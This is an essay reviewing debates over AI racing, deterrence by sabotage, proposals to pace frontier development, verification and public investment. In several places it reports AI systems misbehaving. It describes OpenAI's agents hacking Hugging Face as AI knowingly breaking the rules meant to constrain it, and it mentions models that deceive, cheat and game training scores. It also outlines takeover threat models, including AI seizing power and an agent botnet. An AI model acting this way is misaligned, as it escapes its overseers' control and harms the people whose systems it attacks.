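More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams cut corners in that situation and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

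In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an AI race is more dangerous when every team knows where it stands. The leader then takes only a level of precaution equal to its margin over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between teams. Two teams that know they are level drop nearly all their precautions. This is a concern for frontier AI, where analysts measure leads to the month. But hiding progress is not an obvious remedy, because they also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that lowers enmity.

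The percentages mean little, since nobody can estimate µ for AI. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, which real developers mostly do not.

### Whether racing is the rational choice

Many advocates of racing accept that it is dangerous but think that holding back alone would be worse, because somebody else would build the technology. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes to these advocates the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

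The two philosophers then revise the payoffs in three steps. Each cell shows what one country gets.

| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With catastrophic risks added | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The lower payoff for mutual racing reflects five risks, any of which could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm:

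- AI with goals of its own takes power from people.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Many smaller disruptions pile up until societies can no longer recover.
- People hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until they have lost control without any single AI having disobeyed.

These risks rest on different assumptions, so ruling out one is little reason to dismiss the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five has a 5% chance of happening and that they are independent. The chance of at least one is then 23%. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its users intend would remove only the first risk, lowering that chance to 19%. If haste instead raised each of the five risks from 5% to 8%, the chance of at least one would be 34%.

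There is already some evidence for the first risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the investigations as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. The incident does not show that haste caused the agents' behavior.

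The revised tables are less persuasive than the list of risks. Lowering the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 changes no decisions, because racing still has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made a stronger case by also lowering the payoff of 4 for racing alone on the grounds that a country that does so can still lose control of its AI. They reduce it to 3 only because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. Even then, racing is never worse than restraint. Restraint becomes the better response to a rival's restraint only in the last row, where they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 on the grounds that countries could share safety research, agree on rules and check each other's compliance.

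The result is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. With the payoffs in the last row, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is more than one in three. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the same dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone, which lowers the required chance to one in nine. Nobody measured these numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their payoffs matters, but a government can't work out from the order alone how much trust it needs.

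Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, avoid choosing numbers by deriving the condition that separates the two situations. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either country speeds up, both bear an expected cost c from the added danger. A cautious country facing a hasty one still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when:

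(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If being first is worth 100 more than being second, a cautious country has a 30% chance of beating a faster rival, and countries moving at the same speed have equal chances, then speeding up raises a country's chance by 20 percentage points, which is worth 20. Restraint by both sides can then last only if the expected harm from the shared danger exceeds 20. Anything that shrinks the advantage of being first makes restraint easier, including the distillation that American companies are trying to stop. Restraint is also easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one year and steady development brings good returns in the meantime, because a country that breaks an agreement gives up years of those returns.

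Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, this formula gives no reason to hold back against a rival that is certain to race. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the danger is the same whether one country speeds up or both do, so the second adds no danger by joining in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do in that case, but they argue that no rival is certain to race and that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

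### Provoking the rival

Katzke and Futerman start from the racing advocates' belief that superintelligence would let its first owner dominate everyone else. If so, every nuclear-armed rival has to treat an American state project as a threat to its survival. A rival can try to steal the results, as Soviet spies did with the Manhattan Project, and stay close behind. If security prevents that, the rival has a reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeds.

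They see three ways to escape this, and none of them helps the advocates:

- China may not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then there is no race to win.
- The United States might keep the project secret, but a project that size would show in its use of electricity, chips and staff.
- China might think it can win, but only if the race is very close, and then the leader has no time to spare for safety.

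Tight security would also concentrate the work in a few places, where it would be easier to destroy. This vulnerability is a serious drawback of pooling the American companies' chips in a national project.

Winning would also create a danger at home. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the voters. That could make a coup much easier, even if the project began as a defence of democracy.

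Katzke and Futerman concede that a rational government might build superintelligence anyway. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, building is the safer choice. This is probably the most persuasive argument for racing, but it assumes that the two outcomes are equally bad, which many people would reject, and that the 20% is fixed. If an American project raised the chance of a Chinese one, or of a war over superintelligence, building could easily be the riskier choice.

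Opponents of racing differ on how likely an attack is. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly started a military conflict. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful. They think officials will tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither country would lightly attack a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. They worry more about a crisis that starts for another reason, above all over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Each government might then fear that the other's AI could find its submarines or disable its missiles, and that fear would make both quicker to attack even if it were unfounded.

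The argument about provocation applies to some kinds of public investment much more than others. A merged national project that openly aimed for superintelligence would be provocative, but faster grid connections or university research computing would be much less so. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from the ordinary wish to stay ahead in technology.

### Deterrence through sabotage

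In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that countries deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. Their idea, which AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises, is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Rivals would start with covert action and cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would have to agree on clear steps of escalation, let others see their AI infrastructure, and build data centres away from cities.

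Rivals' threats to attack would remove much of the point of a national rush to build superintelligence, because an attack would become more likely as the project neared success. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence could buy time but doubt that it would last. Better methods and cheaper chips would eventually let a country make progress without huge data centres, leaving its rivals no obvious target. If developers protected their systems well against hacking, missiles would be the only threat left. The threatening country could also be wrong about what a building contained.

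AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on this last difficulty. The abilities of a model in training are much harder for inspectors to judge from outside than the size of a missile arsenal. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway, since no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent superiority. That is a good argument for preparing rules and hotlines now, but it does not show that the threats would keep the peace.

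### Whether safety research needs faster progress

Some supporters of rapid investment argue that safety researchers need frontier models. Results from a weak model may not apply to a stronger one, so researchers cannot learn to control very capable systems until such systems exist. They can also use capable models to do some of their work. If safety advances only when capability does, slowing capability would slow safety research too, with little benefit.

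OpenAI's Superalignment team, where Aschenbrenner worked, planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and use it to make more powerful systems safe. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never gave it the fifth of the company's computing power it had promised. Better models can help safety research only if somebody sets aside the chips and people to use them, and a race makes that harder.

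Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that speed gives researchers less time with each generation of models. Suppose a generation lasts a year at the normal pace and six months in a race. Researchers would have to be twice as productive to learn as much about each generation. AI assistants might make that possible, but only if they speed up safety work at least as much as everything else.

Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but this is useful only if someone in the race is able to stop. Many precautions, such as treaties, laws and police work against misuse, are not technical. They take time to arrange, and a more capable model shortens that time only a little.

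The argument is a good reason to give safety researchers early access to the best models and plenty of computing power, both of which public money could pay for. It only weakly supports building the next model sooner, because researchers have not finished studying the current one.

### What delay costs

If AI can cure diseases and make people richer, delaying it harms people, although nobody can say in advance who they are.

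If advanced AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, and a disaster would destroy all of them, a one-year delay would lose about 2% of the total. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than about two percentage points. For a patient who will die within five years without a new drug, the same delay would use up at least a fifth of the remaining time. The elderly and the seriously ill therefore have a much stronger case for haste than the young do.

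In practice, the losses from a delay at the frontier would probably be smaller than this, because hospitals and firms could keep adopting existing models.

### Whether a cautious leader makes everyone safer

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety. The race model partly supports him, since a leader takes more precautions as its margin grows if its rivals know its position. But the relevant margin is over the runner-up, and an American company's closest rival is usually another American company. A subsidy that helped all of them equally would widen the gap to China but leave each company under the same pressure from the others.

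Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner takes several difficult things for granted. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, and then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. The United States would also have to want such rules, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe.

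Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader who puts safety first. Each country either pauses, which they treat as completely safe, or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. They based the 15% on surveys of expert opinion. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race.

Suppose the leading country would have an 88% chance of winning if both countries behaved alike, and both consider a catastrophe twice as bad as a win is good. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, the model predicts that the leader will pause and the follower will race. The pause raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, but the risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both had raced. In this model, a cautious leader makes the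 world safer by slowing down and accepting a much greater chance of defeat. A government that invested in a lead but never slowed down would gain no safety from it.

### What precautions cost

Scott Alexander argues in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety rules would hardly slow AI companies down. The main American proposals of 2025 would require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test models for dangerous abilities. Alexander estimated that the testing would cost a company about $25 million, or a thousandth of the price of training a future model. People at AI companies told him that paperwork and delay would bring the total to about 1% of the training cost, and he allowed another 1% for stricter rules later. An American compute advantage of 10 to 1 would then shrink to about 9.8 to 1.

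That would shorten the United States' lead by about three days, using the rule of thumb that each doubling of the compute ratio adds 3.25 months. Alexander compares this with selling advanced chips to China, which could cut the ratio to about 2 to 1 and so shorten the lead by more than seven months.

Alexander's percentage is probably too low, because he assumed that the next model would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. If OpenAI still divides its compute as it did in 2024 and 2025, final training runs will take about a twentieth of this year's $50 billion, or $2.5 billion. His estimate of the full cost of compliance, $250 million, would then be 10% of training costs instead of 1%. Even so, the loss would be about two weeks.

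Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. Cybersecurity rules make it harder for spies to steal a model, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. Light rules now could also prevent an accident that would lead to much heavier ones, as the attacks of September 2001 led to heavier rules for aviation.

But these rules place little burden on companies because they mostly require testing and reporting. If testing turns up nothing serious, the company loses a few days. If a model turns out to deceive its users or to be able to help build a weapon, the company has to decide whether to hold it back, and every month of delay shortens its lead by a month. Alexander's estimate doesn't include that delay, which a developer in a close race has the most reason to avoid.

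## Proposals to pace or redirect frontier development

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve, without stopping development. Most pacing proposals try to get every frontier developer to accept the same limits, so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Their supporters usually agree with advocates of fast investment that capabilities are rising quickly and will be worth a great deal. They disagree about premise 6, because they think the added risk is growing faster than anyone can deal with it, and that the next chip or researcher would therefore do more good in safety, security or adoption than in building a more capable model.

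### The employees' letter

At the end of July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, which Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces in full. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

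The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Zvi thinks this helps explain the number of signatures, since people could sign without believing that the danger was close. It also means the signatures don't show how many employees would support a slowdown. But the signatories see unreleased models and earn their living from faster progress, so their worry is better evidence than the same worry from outsiders.

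### Amodei's plan

In September Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slowing down straight away. Amodei gave two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The other was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within six to 12 months, a group of agents with the same faults and more skill could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

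- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent testers such as METR would get ongoing access to each company, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and OpenAI soon did the same.
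- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some useful agreements are legally difficult and need government support. (Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.)
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

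Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. Studying that year's weak models to learn how to control strong ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

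Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead, which is hard to combine with a slowdown. He said in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If China kept its current pace, a one-year American slowdown would use up the whole lead. The plan therefore works only if China slows down too. That could happen through an agreement, through tighter chip controls, or because Chinese developers who copy American models would have less to copy. Amodei supports three bills to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, but nobody knows how much they would slow China.

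### What a short delay achieves

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation and announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (getting models to behave as people intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

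The AI Futures Project estimated how much time such measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these medians:

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for research | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
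| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain. They are based on a wait that starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to models. The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can still run experiments and improve existing models, and the delayed training run can use whatever they discover. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model and forces researchers to work with older tools.

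Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks is a large part of one company's lead over its rivals but barely changes when the field as a whole reaches a given capability. This is a good argument for a rule that covers every company, since one that waits alone loses much of its lead and makes development only a little safer.

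### Limits on capability

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could not understand it. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. To pass the first limit, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what a model is doing.

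OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. Altman and Brockman say that the company lost ground as a result and did not know whether its rivals were taking similar care. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, notes that Altman and Brockman do not specify who would enforce the proposed limits or what governments would do.

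Any limit needs a measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(average of ln p), perplexity = e^loss

Here p is the probability that the model gave the token that came next. A better model gives the right token a higher probability, so its loss and perplexity are lower. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, a typical probability for the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Pachocki argues that these small improvements brought fluent conversation, then step-by-step reasoning, then advanced hacking and mathematics. Benchmarks go out of date within a few years, but developers have used this measure since the earliest language models.

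Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses too much of what makes models capable. It covers only pretraining, while reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

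| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the number and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Badly designed practice tasks can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want, so the limit could make models less safe.

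Pachocki accepts that loss figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from reasoning techniques. Altman and Brockman would use perplexity alongside other tests, so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Perplexity may still be useful as a warning, because it could indicate how much ability further training might bring out of a model before anyone has tried. Kaplan's alternatives include capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors, and a waiting period like Amodei's.

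Limits on training compute have a similar weakness. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a threshold at that level would not have covered them.

### The Institute for Progress report

In August the Institute for Progress published a report for American policymakers examining the employees' reasoning. It found some evidence that companies are close to automating AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and a simple METR forecast is that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The evidence that automation would speed up progress was mixed at the time, though METR's measurements at Anthropic have since strengthened it. The Institute considered three dangers plausible but hard to measure: attacks that arrive before defences are ready, loss of control over AI, and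 a company whose private models are far ahead of everyone else's.

The Institute also thought "pacing" too vague a term to guide policy, and proposed a definition. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand attacks. Capabilities might still improve much faster under this kind of pacing than they do today. The Institute wants to prevent jumps as large as Mythos from happening every day.

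For now, the Institute recommends only preparation. Its 23 recommendations are meant to focus on serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless. They are also meant to avoid penalising careful companies and countries or creating a regulator that officials could easily abuse. One would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year, about what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together are spending on capital every hour this year.

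Seven of the 23 proposals aim to extend the American lead. They include stricter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, protection against distillation and theft, an adequate electricity supply, and data centre construction. Like Aschenbrenner, the Institute wants a longer lead because it would give the United States more time to deal with the risks. It also fears that a frightened public could demand a much cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres, which would hold back AI's uses in medicine and business along with its riskiest research.

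The weak point of these measures is the order in which they would take effect. Congress could approve power lines and data centres soon, but the thresholds don't exist yet, and the Institute leaves CAISI to write the guidelines. Without thresholds, companies could use the new chips for the research that worries the Institute. Security against theft avoids this problem because it protects the lead without speeding up development.

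### Washington and Beijing

Altman, Elon Musk and the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's first essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also promised a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed the rapid construction of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

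Nvidia's Jensen Huang took part in the White House meeting. Nvidia sells chips, so it has more to gain from voluntary controls than from binding limits. Even so, the accord gives companies a starting point, and Altman has suggested using it to discuss limits based on perplexity.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and shut it out of global AI governance. The complaint has some basis. Amodei wants China to accept limits eventually, but he also wants stricter chip controls and a lasting American lead, and a country that is behind has little reason to agree to stay there. But Beijing has not rejected all cooperation. China's top diplomat has said that China is speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor's *View*. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its existing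 AI talks with Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance.

### Whether companies can regulate themselves

The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November training date or will see the new run begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. It had already listed a delay of more than a month as a business risk in its October filing for investors, and it kept releasing products throughout. The post still accepts that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

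Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on big technology companies to regulate themselves. He proposes legislation that includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block dangerous models, even those a company uses only internally. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The new Democratic Congress may try to pass something like this, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may respond coolly.

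Zvi doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company determined to get around them. He notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another for its own use. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks disputes over individual decisions are unavoidable, because nobody yet knows how to assess these risks reliably. He would rather cap the compute companies use for AI research.

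### Those who find pacing too weak

Lifland thinks people will need many years, rather than one or two, to learn how to confidently align superintelligence. The American lead is far shorter than that, so he considers an international agreement necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

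Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. According to Zvi, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi complains that Amodei gives no reason for believing companies can do so and does not say whether he would support a pause that included China.

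The disagreement depends mostly on how hard alignment is. If it needs a year or two of careful work, chip controls and a modest slowdown might provide enough time. If it needs ten years, a 90-day waiting period would provide only a small part of that. Researchers have no reliable way to estimate which is closer.

### Verification

Any limit will fail if developers suspect that their rivals are ignoring it, so pacing depends on someone being able to verify compliance. Within one country, embedded evaluators are the most direct way to do this. They could read internal messages, look at training records and ask staff what a model is being used for. But according to Zvi, companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's removal of most of METR's strongest evidence from its published report shows the same difficulty.

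Evaluators also need clear rules. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts work on safety, alignment and security, and Anthropic decides which projects count. Research into why a model makes mistakes, for example, could make it both safer and more capable. A measure such as perplexity would still require judgement. OpenAI calculates its figures with its own code, so outsiders can't verify them. Zvi explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies divide text into tokens differently and use different data. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

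Checking another country's compliance is harder. Satellites can find a large data centre, and its power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips it holds, but neither reveals what the chips are doing. This is a particular problem for the Institute for Progress's kind of pacing, in which companies move chips from research to serving customers. The chips may stay in the same building and use about as much electricity as before.

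Inspectors would also have to watch continuously. At 40% of top speed, the 3.7 million H100-equivalents planned for Meta's Hyperion site could carry out 10^26 operations in about 19 hours. Most of this year's Claude models took fewer operations than that to train. An inspector who visited once a month could easily miss a run that short.

The Institute for Progress recommends spending on verification well before any treaty. CAISI and the industry would develop tools that report how chips are being used, test them on real hardware, and plan a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. Intelligence agencies would look for ways to monitor computing in other countries without those countries' help. None of this is yet ready for use in a treaty, so a global agreement signed now would rest mostly on trust.

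### Investing while pacing

Slowing frontier development would not necessarily reduce spending on AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* would have the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years while data centres and the economy continued to grow. "We're not exactly de-growthers," the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor. Semafor's columnist argues that today's models could support years of innovation, but that realising the benefits would require more data centres.

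Moving chips from research to customers might also slow progress less than one would expect. A company that splits its compute evenly between the two, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, could move a fifth of its research chips to customers and serve them with 20% more compute. If compute counts for about 45% of research input, as Greenblatt assumes, that input would fall by only about 10% (0.8^0.45 ≈ 0.90).

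By the same arithmetic, a modest shift would slow research only a little. To halve its research input, the company would have to give up nearly 80% of its research compute (0.21^0.45 ≈ 0.5). The cut could be somewhat smaller, since the AI agents that now do much of the research also need chips. But to cancel out the recent doubling in pace, a government would need far more than a mild incentive.

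Public money would also go to different things, such as vaccines against an engineered virus or verification tools that mainly help governments trust each other, which companies have little reason to fund. Companies will pay for some security, but a stolen model also harms people who never bought it. Grid connections would keep their value whether or not research slowed. A huge site built for a single training run would be a riskier investment than several smaller ones near users, because a limit on capability could prevent that run.

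## Deciding under uncertain forecasts

Expert forecasts for the arrival of very capable AI range from 2027 to well after 2050, but a finance minister still has to write a budget this year. Sarma and colleagues think governments cannot wait for the experts to agree, because the disagreement may last until events show who was right. Governments therefore have to act on forecasts that they know could be wrong by decades.

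### Two opposite asymmetries

Some advocates of early action compare the two mistakes a government could make instead of relying on forecast dates. Matt Clifford called investing a "crucial asymmetric bet" in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which UK ministers had commissioned from him. If Britain invests and progress slows, it still has better infrastructure, more trained people and today's models to use. If it does not invest and progress continues, other countries may make the important decisions about science, technology and work.

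If the government invests rapidly and AI progress then slows, its loss depends on what it bought. Clifford's recommendations include scholarships and public datasets, which would keep their value if progress slowed. They also include a 20-fold expansion of public research computing by 2030, and most of the money for that would go on chips, which lose value quickly.

Winter and Bullock (2026) make an extreme version of this argument in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to spend almost without limit on the capacity to regulate AI well, in case regulation becomes necessary. They write that even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. For a $1 billion programme, that would require a benefit of $20 trillion (0.05 × $20 trillion is $1 trillion), or about a fifth of the world's yearly output. A programme that prevented a catastrophe might be worth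 that much, but few could plausibly do so.

Winter and Bullock limit their argument to measures that hardly slow innovation, such as reporting rules, whistleblower protection and government testing. The only serious cost of these measures is money. The argument doesn't extend to a national training cluster, which could also do harm by speeding up a race. Sarma and colleagues warn that appeals to asymmetry can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. The harm from overreacting is also easy to overlook, because nobody can count the research that never started.

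Narayanan and Kapoor make the opposite case in Part IV of *AI as Normal Technology*. A government that expects uncontrollable superintelligence might allow only a few companies to build powerful AI. If AI turned out to be more like electricity, the government would have concentrated the market unnecessarily. Thousands of products would depend on the same few models and share their flaws, and few outside researchers would be able to study those models.

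The May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not causing the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. In one of its examples, the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

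The two essays are mostly about restrictions and say little about subsidies, but the same reasoning applies to a state-run AGI project, which would also put the technology in very few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions to escalate because they see no bottleneck for AI comparable to enriched uranium, which nuclear weapons need and which makes nuclear controls work to some extent. Governments would have to keep tightening AI restrictions to achieve the same effect. China's shortage of advanced chips shows that they are a partial bottleneck, but export controls have not kept strong open-weight models more than a few months behind the frontier, so the controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from criminals.

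Their alternative is resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They would fund defences for hospitals and power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA, require companies to report failures, and pay for research on how attackers actually use AI. To spread AI's benefits, they would invest in training, open government data and a more reliable grid. They think most of this is worth doing however AI develops, and admit that American governments have so far done little of it.

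One group of their measures is a gamble, though. They recommend that governments cautiously promote competition through open model releases, while acknowledging that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would be ready to change course if AI developed differently than they expect, but a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. So they too accept harm in a future they consider unlikely. Comparing their gamble with Clifford's requires estimates of how likely that future is and how much harm the open releases would do in it.

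### A break-even calculation

Let p be the chance that very capable AI arrives within the planning period. If it does, a government that has invested gains a benefit B but also suffers h, the added harm from having moved fast. If it does not arrive, the government has wasted C. Not investing counts as zero in both cases. Investing pays if:

p × (B − h) > (1 − p) × C

When B is greater than h, this is the same as:

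p > C / (B − h + C)

The table gives the lowest chance at which investing pays when B is 200. All the numbers are invented and only their proportions matter.

| Cost wasted if AI does not arrive (C) | Added harm h = 50 | h = 100 | h = 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 9% | 33% |
| 30 | 17% | 23% | 60% |
| 60 | 29% | 38% | 75% |

If h is greater than B, investing is never worthwhile, however likely very capable AI is. People who think that speed leads to catastrophe can therefore agree with every date Aschenbrenner forecasts and still oppose the investment.

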